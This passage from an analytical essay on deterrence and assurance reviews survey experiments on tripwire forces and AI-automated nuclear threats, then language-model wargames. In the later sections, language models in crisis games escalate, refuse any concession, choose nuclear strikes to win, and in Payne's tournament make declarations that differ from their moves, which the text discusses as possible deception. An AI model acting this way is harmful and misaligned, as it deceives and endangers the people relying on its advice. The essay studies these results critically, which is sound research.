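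To decide whether an ally dragged the United States into a conflict, a researcher has to judge whether Washington would have stayed out without the alliance. The low number of such cases may also reflect careful treaty drafting. American treaties often limit the territory they cover or let each member decide how to respond. These loopholes leave the guarantor freer to choose its response but reassure the ally less, and a count of disputes can't measure that loss of reassurance.

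### Small forces at the front

A government can station troops on an ally's territory to make its promise to defend the ally more believable. A tripwire force is too small to stop or seriously slow an attack, but its soldiers would probably die in one. Schelling used the Western garrison in Berlin as his example, and thought the soldiers' deaths would compel the United States to fight.

Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that tripwire forces add little to deterrence, partly because a government can choose not to retaliate when its soldiers are killed. President Roosevelt did not order retaliation after attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people in October 1941, and the United States withdrew from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing troops there. Even an attacker that expects intervention may hope to seize its objective quickly and then make it too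 difficult to retake.

Reiter and Poast rely on three case studies instead of statistics. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked for Soviet support to invade the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were in the South, and Kim said there could be 20,000, compared with 60,000 in the South Korean army. Stalin refused, partly because of the American troops. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved an invasion in April 1950 and told Kim, "The war should be quick and speedy."

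The documents show that Stalin paid attention to the troops and to how fast the North could win. They don't isolate the effect of the withdrawal, because the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the communists won the Chinese civil war during the same months. Reiter and Poast accept that the withdrawal may not have been decisive. In their third case, they argue that a large British force in Belgium before the war would have deterred Germany in 1914. This case is weaker because no such force was there. German planners said that British troops would make the advance much harder, but Belgium was neutral, and Germany might have changed its plans in response.

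The Soviet Union never attacked the garrison in Berlin, which seems to support Schelling. Reiter and Poast reply that the archives show no Soviet plan to invade West Berlin, so the troops had no attack to deter. This criticism is fair but not conclusive, because Soviet leaders would have had no reason to plan an invasion if the garrison made one seem obviously foolish. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that a tripwire can deter under some conditions because nationalism can bind a government to avenge even a small force.

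If Reiter and Poast are right, a government that wants to reassure an ally has to send a force large enough to affect the fighting, and a force that large is more likely than a small one to alarm the rival.

### The two claims against the data

On the first claim, just over 30 percent of Sechser and Fuhrmann's challengers got everything they demanded without using force, so changing the status quo without war is fairly common. But a demand that ended peacefully may still have carried a serious risk of war, and none of these datasets records how likely war was when the government made the demand. Threats backed by mobilization succeeded more often, which fits the narrower version of the claim that the bargaining models support, but the strict version remains untested.

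The data on alliances bear on only part of the second claim. Leeds and Beckley give some reason to think that a state can promise to defend its allies without starting more wars or losing control of its own decisions. Neither measures how much influence a state gives up by making the promise. None of these studies counts concessions made to calm a rival, so they can't show whether reassuring a rival this way usually requires giving up influence. Testing this would require a list of such concessions, including those that rivals ignored, and some measure of what each state could obtain before and after making them.

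These datasets also contain almost no cases involving AI. Sechser's threats end in 2001 and Leeds's disputes in 1944, so their patterns could mislead anyone who applied them to newer weapons. If AI made failed threats less harmful to the states that made them, as the arsenal did in the example with ten disputes, states might make more threats and succeed with a smaller share of them. Pressure would then look less useful even though states were gaining more from it and running a greater risk of war.

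## Survey experiments on threats and assurances

Survey experiments can separate the effect of a threat from a government's reasons for making it. Researchers write several versions of an imaginary crisis and randomly assign each participant to read one. Because the groups are otherwise alike on average, researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the version they read, if those differences are larger than chance would explain.

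### What the method can show

Smaller groups differ more by chance. With 400 people in each, two groups that read the same version could easily differ by up to 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. With 58 in each, they could differ by 18 points. Small groups are a serious problem for studies of politicians, since few politicians agree to take part. Researchers can get around this by showing every politician all the versions and comparing each person's answers, which makes small effects easier to detect.

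Survey respondents read a few paragraphs and have nothing at stake. A leader in a crisis has secret reports, advisers who disagree, very little time and responsibility for the result, and a survey can't show how these conditions would change the answers. Respondents also fill in details that the researchers left out. If they read that a rival has kept its past agreements, they may assume its government is friendlier in general and respond to that rather than to its record.

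Most experiments use ordinary citizens, who don't decide whether to go to war. But Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from citizens and elites, and found that the effect had the same direction in over 98 percent of them and a similar size in almost 90 percent. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites this finding but warns that the gaps between citizens and elites have been larger on nuclear questions. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* reports identical experiments on American citizens and State Department employees. The officials were more opposed to attacking democracies, and had stronger preferences about war and peace overall. Results from the public therefore predict the direction of an effect on officials better than its size.

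### Gambling to avoid a loss

In the bargaining examples, a leader's acceptance of risk depended on how the leader valued different shares of a prize. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied how people actually choose. In one experiment in *Prospect Theory* (1979), they asked a group to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds, then choosing between another 500 for certain and a coin toss for another 1,000 or nothing. Eighty-four percent took the certain 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000, then choosing between losing 500 for certain and a coin toss between losing 1,000 and losing nothing. In this group, 69 percent chose the coin toss.

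Both groups faced the same choice between a certain 1,500 and a coin toss that would leave them with 1,000 or 2,000, which also averages 1,500. Most of the second group were risk-acceptant in the strict sense and most of the first group were risk-averse, only because the groups started from different points.

Kahneman and Tversky also argued that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In the earlier brinkmanship example, a defender would run up to an 11 percent risk of disaster to keep a territory, and a challenger would run up to 10 percent to take it. If each side counts every loss double, the defender's limit stays at 11 percent, because losing the territory and suffering the disaster both count double. The challenger's limit falls to about 5 percent, because the disaster counts double but gaining the territory does not. So the state that wants to keep what it has would take more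 risk than the challenger, whereas revisionist states are usually seen as the bigger risk-takers.

But a revisionist government may not think of itself as seeking a gain. Khrushchev may have seen his demands over Berlin as a way to avoid losing East Germany. A state that has just seized territory may start to see it as its own while the previous owner still sees it as theirs, and then both may gamble to avoid a loss. Nobody can directly observe the starting point from which a government measures gains and losses, so an analyst may be tempted to choose whichever one explains what the government did.

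Kahneman and Tversky found that people become cautious about large but very unlikely losses. Most would rather lose a small sum for certain than face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a large one. A leader who is about to lose a territory, and could save it only by running a small risk of nuclear war, faces both a likely loss and an unlikely but much larger one. The experiments don't show whether the leader's willingness to gamble to avoid the first loss would be stronger than caution about the second.

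Evidence on elites is mixed. Cebul and colleagues cite research that elites are more patient than the public, better at anticipating an opponent, and less prone to gamble to avoid losses. But when Lior Sheffer and colleagues tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel in 2018, they found that the framing of a choice strongly affected how much risk the politicians took. Experience in office may therefore not remove the effect.

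### Whether people believe a stronger state's promise

If the assurance dilemma holds, greater power makes a state's threats easier to believe but its promises harder to believe. Cebul and colleagues tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. In their scenario, set in 2025, China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. The experts in the scenario explain that China would harass American forces in the East China Sea to push them out of the region.

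The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then answered as if they were advising the government.

| Answer | Effect of Chinese superiority | Effect of having kept the earlier deal |
|---|---|---|
| China will act if the US refuses (0–4) | +0.40 | About 0 |
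| China will show restraint if the US concedes (0–4) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| The US should resist the demand (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Chinese superiority made China's promise less believable, as the theory predicts, but it made the threat more believable by about twice as much, so people were less willing to resist a stronger China. This seems to conflict with Sechser's data, in which challengers that outspent their targets succeeded less often. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater strength could still make the threat more believable. When a target is already sure that defiance will bring punishment, as a weak state facing the United States might be, additional strength can mainly increase its fear of being punished even if it complies.

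A record of restraint made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist and did not weaken the threat. This is some evidence against the claim that reassuring a rival means ceding influence, since here the more reassuring China got more of what it wanted. But China had earned its reputation by making no further demands on Vietnam for five years, so it gave up some influence over one neighbor and later gained some over a stronger rival. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what China could have taken from Vietnam, which the experiment didn't measure.

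The effects are modest, and the estimates of why they occurred are less certain than the effects themselves. The researchers calculated that superiority made people more willing to resist by making the promise less credible, and less willing by making the threat more credible. This calculation assumes that no other factor influenced both these beliefs and the willingness to resist, and the researchers concede that they can't rule out such a factor.

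Threats can also fail by making people angry. In another set of survey experiments, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence of provocation, in which a threat or an attack makes the target more determined to resist. Their evidence about the reasons was weaker, but pointed to honor, vengeance and concern for reputation. A state that applies more pressure may therefore raise the risk of war without gaining any influence.

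### Troops as a promise to an ally

Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested whether tripwire forces make the American public more willing to fight, as Schelling's argument for them implies. They describe an early experiment in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018). Each of 1,200 participants read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. Fifteen details varied at random, including how many American troops were in the victim's territory.

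Support for intervention was about three percentage points higher when thousands of troops were present than when there were none, and tens of thousands of troops raised it no further. An alliance treaty added about five points. The chance of success and expected casualties had much larger effects. Support was about 15 points lower when the intervention would probably fail than when it was almost certain to succeed, and about 17 points lower when Americans expected more than 10,000 military casualties than when they expected several hundred.

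In these scenarios, the attacker had not yet hit the American troops, so the experiment didn't test Schelling's argument directly, but later experiments did. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) found that attacks on troops raised support for escalation only modestly, and that the increase seemed to come more from a desire for revenge than from concern for the country's reputation. Musgrave and Ward's full article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), concludes that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

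This supports Reiter and Poast's historical argument that a government can choose not to retaliate for its dead soldiers. It doesn't prove that tripwires fail to deter, because a president might care more than the public does about an attack on American troops, or an attacker might wrongly expect the public to be furious. But a government that relies on a small garrison to force it to retaliate is probably less committed than its ally would like.

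If AI-enabled uncrewed weapons cut a war's expected casualties from over 10,000 to several hundred, and the public responded as it did in the experiment, support for defending an ally would rise several times as much as any tripwire could raise it. The ally would have more reason to feel reassured. A rival might be deterred, or it might worry that its opponent would now find other wars easier to start.

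Allies seem to prefer forces that can fight. Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg surveyed defense experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe about small tripwire forces, fighting forces, temporary demonstrations and forces kept offshore. The experts felt safest with fighting forces, such as a permanent base or a large ground deployment. Mastro, in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, doubts that this finding applies to Asia. She argues that a force works as a tripwire because its soldiers are in danger, however many there are, and that its fighting value depends on the enemy it faces. She adds that temporary operations in Asia can be risky. A patrol near Chinese forces could therefore show more resolve than a similar exercise in Europe.

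If Mastro is right, the state raises the risk of war by reassuring its ally, but it may not have to give up any influence. Statements may sometimes provide part of the reassurance. *Reassuring allies in times of crisis* (2025) tested several kinds of American support on South Korean citizens and found statistically significant effects for conventional signals, nuclear signals and diplomatic statements. A statement should alarm a rival less than a large new garrison would. However, citizens may be easier to reassure than the experts Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg surveyed.

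### Automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz used samples of the British public and members of Parliament to test the idea behind Schelling's black box, that delegating a threat to a machine makes it more believable. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin publicly warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there.

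In the first version, Putin doesn't say what Russia will do if NATO ignores him. In the other two, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of a NATO missile or air attack. He keeps the final decision to launch in one of these, while in the other Russia's AI systems will launch automatically once its early-warning systems detect an attack. In both of these, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system has also been turned on.

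Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measures how credible the threat is. They also said whether Britain should help cross it, which measures how effective the threat is. The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 British citizens. All read the vague threat, and then about half read each nuclear threat.

Making the threat explicit had a large effect, with or without automation. The share who thought nuclear use was more likely than not rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Automation added to the effect. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and 20 percent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

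Participants who read the automated version in that study were told explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this wording might exaggerate the difference, since a real system could include an override. In February 2024 they removed it, along with the matching sentence about Putin's control, and repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people. The automated threat was still more credible but no longer significantly more effective, although the estimated effect was in the same direction.

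In October 2024, 117 MPs read all three versions of the threat in the milder wording. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent after the vague threat, 38.5 percent after the explicit threat that Putin controlled, and 39.1 percent after the automated one. The 0.6-point difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from zero. Yet the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven MPs. The table compares the automated threat with the one that Putin controlled.

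| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

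If delegation works as a commitment, people should back down because they find the threat more believable. In the second public sample, delegation made the threat more believable but did not clearly make people more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down, even though they did not find the threat more believable. Even in the first study, the increase in credibility accounted for only about a quarter of the increase in effectiveness.

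Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, since nobody can reason with it, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have expected voters to forgive a retreat more easily if they could blame an unprecedented machine. If the second explanation is right, automation would help a coercer by giving its opponent a better excuse for retreating.

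The accident figures suggest that automated threats also face the assurance dilemma. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use after defiance by 12.3 points, but it also raised the perceived chance of accidental use after compliance by about 13 points. The gap between the two hardly changed, so by this logic the automated threat gave people no more reason to comply than Putin's own threat did.

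The MPs' averages give a similar result. They put the chance of accidental use at 26.3 percent when Putin was in control and 28.2 percent when the system was automated. Complying therefore reduced the perceived chance of a nuclear strike by about 12 points in the first case and 11 in the second. Someone who believed these numbers would back down only if the strike seemed at least eight or nine times as bad as letting Russia fight in Estonia without facing NATO missiles and aircraft. Many people would think it that bad, which may be why even a threat that is less than 40 percent likely to be carried out can have an effect.

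Automation therefore seems to give a revisionist state some additional influence, but the evidence is weakest among the people closest to real decisions. The threats also had drawbacks for the state making them. In the first study, both kinds of explicit nuclear threat made people see Russia as more dangerous, raised support for a significant increase in defense spending, and lowered support for nuclear disarmament. Automation didn't make these reactions significantly stronger, perhaps because the explicit threat had already made them nearly as strong as they could get.

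A leader could easily discount these drawbacks, since the threat helps during the crisis and a rival takes years to build a larger army. The risk of an accident is harder to discount because it begins when the machine is turned on. If other governments share the MPs' beliefs, a state that promises to keep people in control of nuclear launches loses almost no credibility. The MPs' greater willingness to back down suggests that it may still lose a little leverage.

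Participants in the experiment learned from their own intelligence agencies that the system was on, but a real government might suspect that Putin had kept a secret way to stop it. The automated threat would then be little different from an ordinary one. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effect of this uncertainty to future research. They also didn't compare nuclear threats with explicit conventional ones, so the results don't show how much of an explicit threat's effect depends on nuclear weapons.

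### Advice from machines

AI could also affect a crisis by advising the people who still make the decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries would take advice from AI. Participants identified aircraft, some with help from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, but this leveled off among those who knew the most.

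Participants in the experiment identified aircraft but didn't decide whether to shoot at them, and the experiment didn't measure willingness to escalate. But a mistaken identification can start a crisis or make one worse. The pattern fits Horowitz's expectation that people will trust new systems too much at first. Military officers with long training on a particular system might do better than the public did, though they would also work under time pressure that a survey can't reproduce.

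## Crisis games played by people and by language models

In a wargame, players take the parts of governments or commanders, choose moves within a set of rules, and deal with the results. The rival may be another team or an organizer following a script. Unlike people answering a survey question about a crisis, players find out what the rival does next. Researchers have used these games to study crises involving AI, first with people as players and more recently with language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

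### What a few games can show

Crisis games are good at revealing ways for a crisis to go wrong that their organizers had not thought of, but much worse at showing how likely those are. If three of five plays end in war, and the plays are independent, the true chance of war in that game could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. More plays narrow the range only slowly. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington played out a Chinese blockade of Taiwan 26 times for *Lights Out?*. If half of 26 plays ended in war, the range would still run from about 30 to 70 percent.

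Even a thousand plays of a crisis game would measure only the chance of war under that game's rules. A game that opens with a missile attack will probably end in war more often than one that opens with a diplomatic protest.

### A blockade run by machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a game in which China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounted the moves in December 2020.

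The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system advising Chinese commanders. The attack made little difference because the carrier was not very modern. American and Japanese ships then held an exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their missile defenses set to work automatically, and China only watched. Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and it failed.

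China turned to submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at both fleets, the fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had gone on.

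RAND found that players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. Switching missile defenses to automatic is a small version of Schelling's black box. The signal doesn't seem to have achieved much in this game, since China soon tried something else.

RAND also suggests that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. In the game, China could sink a cargo ship and shoot down aircraft without killing anyone, which may have made both steps look safer than they were. But RAND suggests that allies may not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment. If both findings are right, a state could reassure an ally with weapons its rival is less afraid to attack.

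The players also lost control of events partly because the machines acted so fast. But speed can't explain everything, because people made most of the decisions on the American and Japanese side, which sank the submarine.

RAND thinks the safest combination is for people to make the decisions while machines do most of the fighting, because people can stop to think and lost machines are easier to accept than lost lives. The most dangerous is for machines to make the decisions while people are in the line of fire. In RAND's game, the United States and Japan were close to the safe combination and China was close to the dangerous one. But China decided when to escalate, and the United States and Japan mostly reacted, so using AI more cautiously meant giving up some influence. This was only one game, and bolder American players might have taken the initiative with the same machines.

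### When nobody knows how good the rival's AI is

In early 2023 CSIS held two games to test whether knowledge of a rival's AI changes how people handle a crisis, and reported the results in *Algorithmic Stability* (2024). The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They all played Green State, a nuclear power allied with a small country called Orange State. Orange had a dispute at sea with Purple State, another nuclear power.

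The players didn't know that CSIS had scripted Purple's moves. Purple began with a crisis, then launched limited missile strikes on Orange, and finally attacked the forces of both Orange and Green, including Green's early-warning radars. CSIS randomly gave one group of players an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. The other group knew that Purple used AI but not how much or for what.

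The groups did not differ significantly in the mix of diplomatic, economic and military responses they chose, the average force of those responses, the targets they preferred, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But after Purple's final attack, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes that left a way out, while those who didn't know hit back harder, though without nuclear weapons, and described this as escalating to de-escalate.

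The games can't support CSIS's conclusion that AI is not inherently escalatory, because both groups faced a rival that used AI. Each group also had only 14 or 15 players, so the shares choosing a given response could easily differ by 36 percentage points through chance alone, and a real effect could have gone unnoticed. The one significant difference could also be due to chance. If there are no real differences, six independent comparisons have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one significant result.

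Still, the difference is plausible. In the bargaining example, a challenger that knew less about its rival ran a higher risk of war. The players in the game also used force to find out what they were facing. Even in the first round, 60 percent of the responses from the group without the estimate were moderate ones meant to test Purple, compared with 36 percent in the other group. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors, although they realized that Purple's software might mistake this for preparation for an attack. A state might therefore make a crisis safer by telling its rival something about its own military AI, if the information doesn't also show the rival where to strike.

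More recent games have centered on an AI failure. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a player's account of a game that Stanford's Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025. The players on the Chinese side were trying to be cautious in a crisis over Taiwan when one of their AI-enabled systems malfunctioned and fired on an American ship. American politicians called for revenge, and the two countries came close to war. The malfunction was scripted, so the game could show how people might react to such an accident but not how often one would happen.

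### The first games with language models

A language model can play a game many times at little expense, which seems to solve the problem of small samples. For the 2024 paper *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran a game in which one model played eight countries over 14 simulated days. They tested GPT-4, an earlier version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. Each country could choose among 27 actions, from opening negotiations to launching nuclear weapons.

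Elbaum and Panter (2025) later rebuilt the game in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They report that in the original game, every model escalated at first and none brought the level of escalation back down by the end. The models also tended to build up arms. The version of GPT-4 without safety training escalated the most.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario easily swayed them. They also failed to reproduce the differences one would expect between kinds of player.

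### A nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how models behave over a longer crisis in which they could build reputations. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One had more nuclear weapons and the other had a much larger army. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move and declared what it intended to do. Both models then moved at the same time, and their actual moves could differ from the ones they had declared.

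The models chose their moves from a ladder of 30 steps, each with a number between −95 for complete surrender and 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A return to the positions before the crisis was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, a single tactical nuclear strike was 450, a threat to destroy the enemy's cities was 850, and a final warning was 950. The models received descriptions of the steps but not the numbers, so they could not simply pick the highest number.

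After each turn, the program gave territory to the side with the higher number, in proportion to the gap. A side that got five points ahead won. To discount empty threats, Payne had the program score a threat at 850 or 950 as 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear moves also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that raised them one to three steps, and the rival could not tell that it was an accident.

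| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Move matched declaration | 72% of turns | 50% | 75% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached 450 in 95 percent of the games. This figure, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use, also includes the threats at 850 and 950, so fewer games may have had a real nuclear strike. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose scenario warned of an imminent enemy attack. The other two were accidents, one after GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes and the other after it chose a final warning.

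Eight of the 30 steps were concessions, starting with a symbolic gesture. No model chose any of them in the tournament, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return to the original positions, which happened 45 times, about 7 percent of moves. Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

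Threats seldom made the other side back off. After a nuclear move of any kind, from a public warning upward, the rival chose a lower step on the next turn 25 percent of the time. After moves at 450 or above, the figure was 18 percent by one of Payne's counts and 14 percent by another. The rival stepped down after 27 percent of the 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that." These figures would be more useful alongside the rate after milder moves, since some rivals may have been about to step down anyway.

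Payne describes much of the models' behavior as deception. Claude did what it had declared 84 percent of the time at low levels, but at middle levels it went further than it had declared in 70 percent of cases. Claude may have been building trust in order to exploit it, and some of its written reasoning supports that reading. But under the game's detailed rules, a player saw the rival's declaration only after both had moved. A false declaration could damage a player's reputation, but it could not mislead the rival before it moved that turn. The tournament therefore provides little evidence on whether models can use signals to frighten or calm a rival during a crisis.

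### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model, but won three quarters of those with a deadline. Its median peak on the ladder was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It reached 450 in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline.

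In one of these games, a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", chose a tactical nuclear strike, and won. Its rivals often failed to anticipate such moves because they had come to expect restraint. Gemini dismissed one of GPT-5.2's warnings as a bluff shortly before GPT-5.2 launched several nuclear strikes.

With so few games, a change from no wins in four to six in eight would occur about 6 percent of the time even if deadlines had no effect. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise in nuclear moves. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including a threatened surprise attack and a plot to overthrow the government, while the open-ended games were about alliances and shifting power. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.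 He reports, though, that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the surprise-attack scenario, when the program did not enforce the deadline. This is some evidence that the deadline itself made a difference.

Real deadlines are usually less strict than the ones in Payne's games. Khrushchev, for example, let one Berlin deadline pass and later dropped another. Payne's players could not postpone a decision in this way.

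### Whether the rules reward escalation

In Payne's open-ended games, Claude took large risks and won every game, while GPT-5.2 held back and lost. These results are weak evidence that influence requires war risk, because the program gave territory to whichever side chose the higher step. Under that rule a cautious player will nearly always lose to an aggressive one, whatever would happen between real states.

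The rule on empty threats makes bluffing less effective, but it adds to the problem by giving a player a reason to use a nuclear weapon first. If the rival is at 100, a threat at 850 counts as only 350, so the gap is 250. Once either side has used a nuclear weapon, the same threat counts in full, so the gap is 750 and the threat wins about three times as much territory.

In the game, a nuclear catastrophe also counts much like any other defeat. Suppose a player is losing on the last turn and has a 10 percent chance of winning with conventional forces. A nuclear strike would give it a 40 percent chance of winning, a 40 percent chance of an ordinary defeat and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If only winning matters, the player should strike. But if winning is worth 1, losing 0 and catastrophe −9, as in the earlier examples, striking is worth −1.4 and holding back is worth 0.1. Because a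 player who gets far enough ahead wins at once, a large enough strike also ends the game before the victim can retaliate. Between states with second-strike capability, the worst losses would begin at that point.

The scoring alone can't explain why models escalated, because the same scoring applied when GPT-5.2 held back. The models also never saw the numbers, although they could see how territory changed after each turn. The scoring explains much better why the cautious models lost. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and they finished less than half a point apart. When Claude played itself, the game had reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and one side had won by the seventh. When both sides held back, they were therefore safe and gave up almost nothing, as in Jervis's Stag Hunt,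 but restraint failed when only one side practiced it.

The scenarios also gave the models reasons not to concede. The models read in the alliance game that backing down would make allies defect, and in the surprise-attack game that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." A model that refused to concede may simply have taken these warnings as true. Claude did not always do this. In one game it pointed out that the intelligence had significant gaps and began by returning to the original positions, though it later won by escalating.

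### A benchmark without a winner

A researcher can avoid the scoring problem by asking a model for advice without keeping score. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and posed them to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. About half the scenarios were crises. The others were about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, or stopping another state from acquiring them. The researchers produced 9,514 versions by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put each version to every model five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

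In the crises, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. ERNIE chose one of the two nuclear options least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 percent. Almost all of these answers recommended only a threat. No model recommended using nuclear force in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

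This figure counts decisions, while the tournament figure of 95 percent counts games that reached 450. If each decision carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a 20-turn game would be about 55 percent, because two players make 40 decisions. Payne's tables list 28 moves at 450 or above that had another turn after them, out of about 650 moves. Even if every player's last move had also been at that level, the total would be only 11 percent of moves. The models made extreme moves less often than the 95 percent figure suggests, although one such move was enough to change a whole game.

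The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear one in another. DeepSeek did this 42 percent of the time. You can therefore learn little about a model from a single run. Nor is a consistent model necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent and recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

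Models that avoided force in a crisis did not necessarily cooperate on arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. GLM and Gemini refused about 70 percent of the time. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under conditions. These proposals resemble Jervis's advice to divide an agreement into steps that each side can check. A model cannot propose such conditions when it must choose between "cooperate" and "do not cooperate".

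### Turning a model toward caution

Elbaum and Panter tested whether a user with no technical training could make a model escalate less. They repeated Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each action from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for a nuclear attack. They changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, and added fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

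| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Each change was tested in ten games. A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 percent, so asking the model to think about de-escalation worked better than giving it facts. The countries launched about six nuclear attacks in ten games without the de-escalation instruction and none with it. They still became more hostile as the game went on, but they ended less hostile than they did without the instruction.

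Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature. Their evidence comes from one small model and, more importantly, they acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model that always recommended giving way would score very well on restraint. The study shows that a user can make a model less likely to escalate, but it does not measure how much influence a government would give up by following its more restrained advice.

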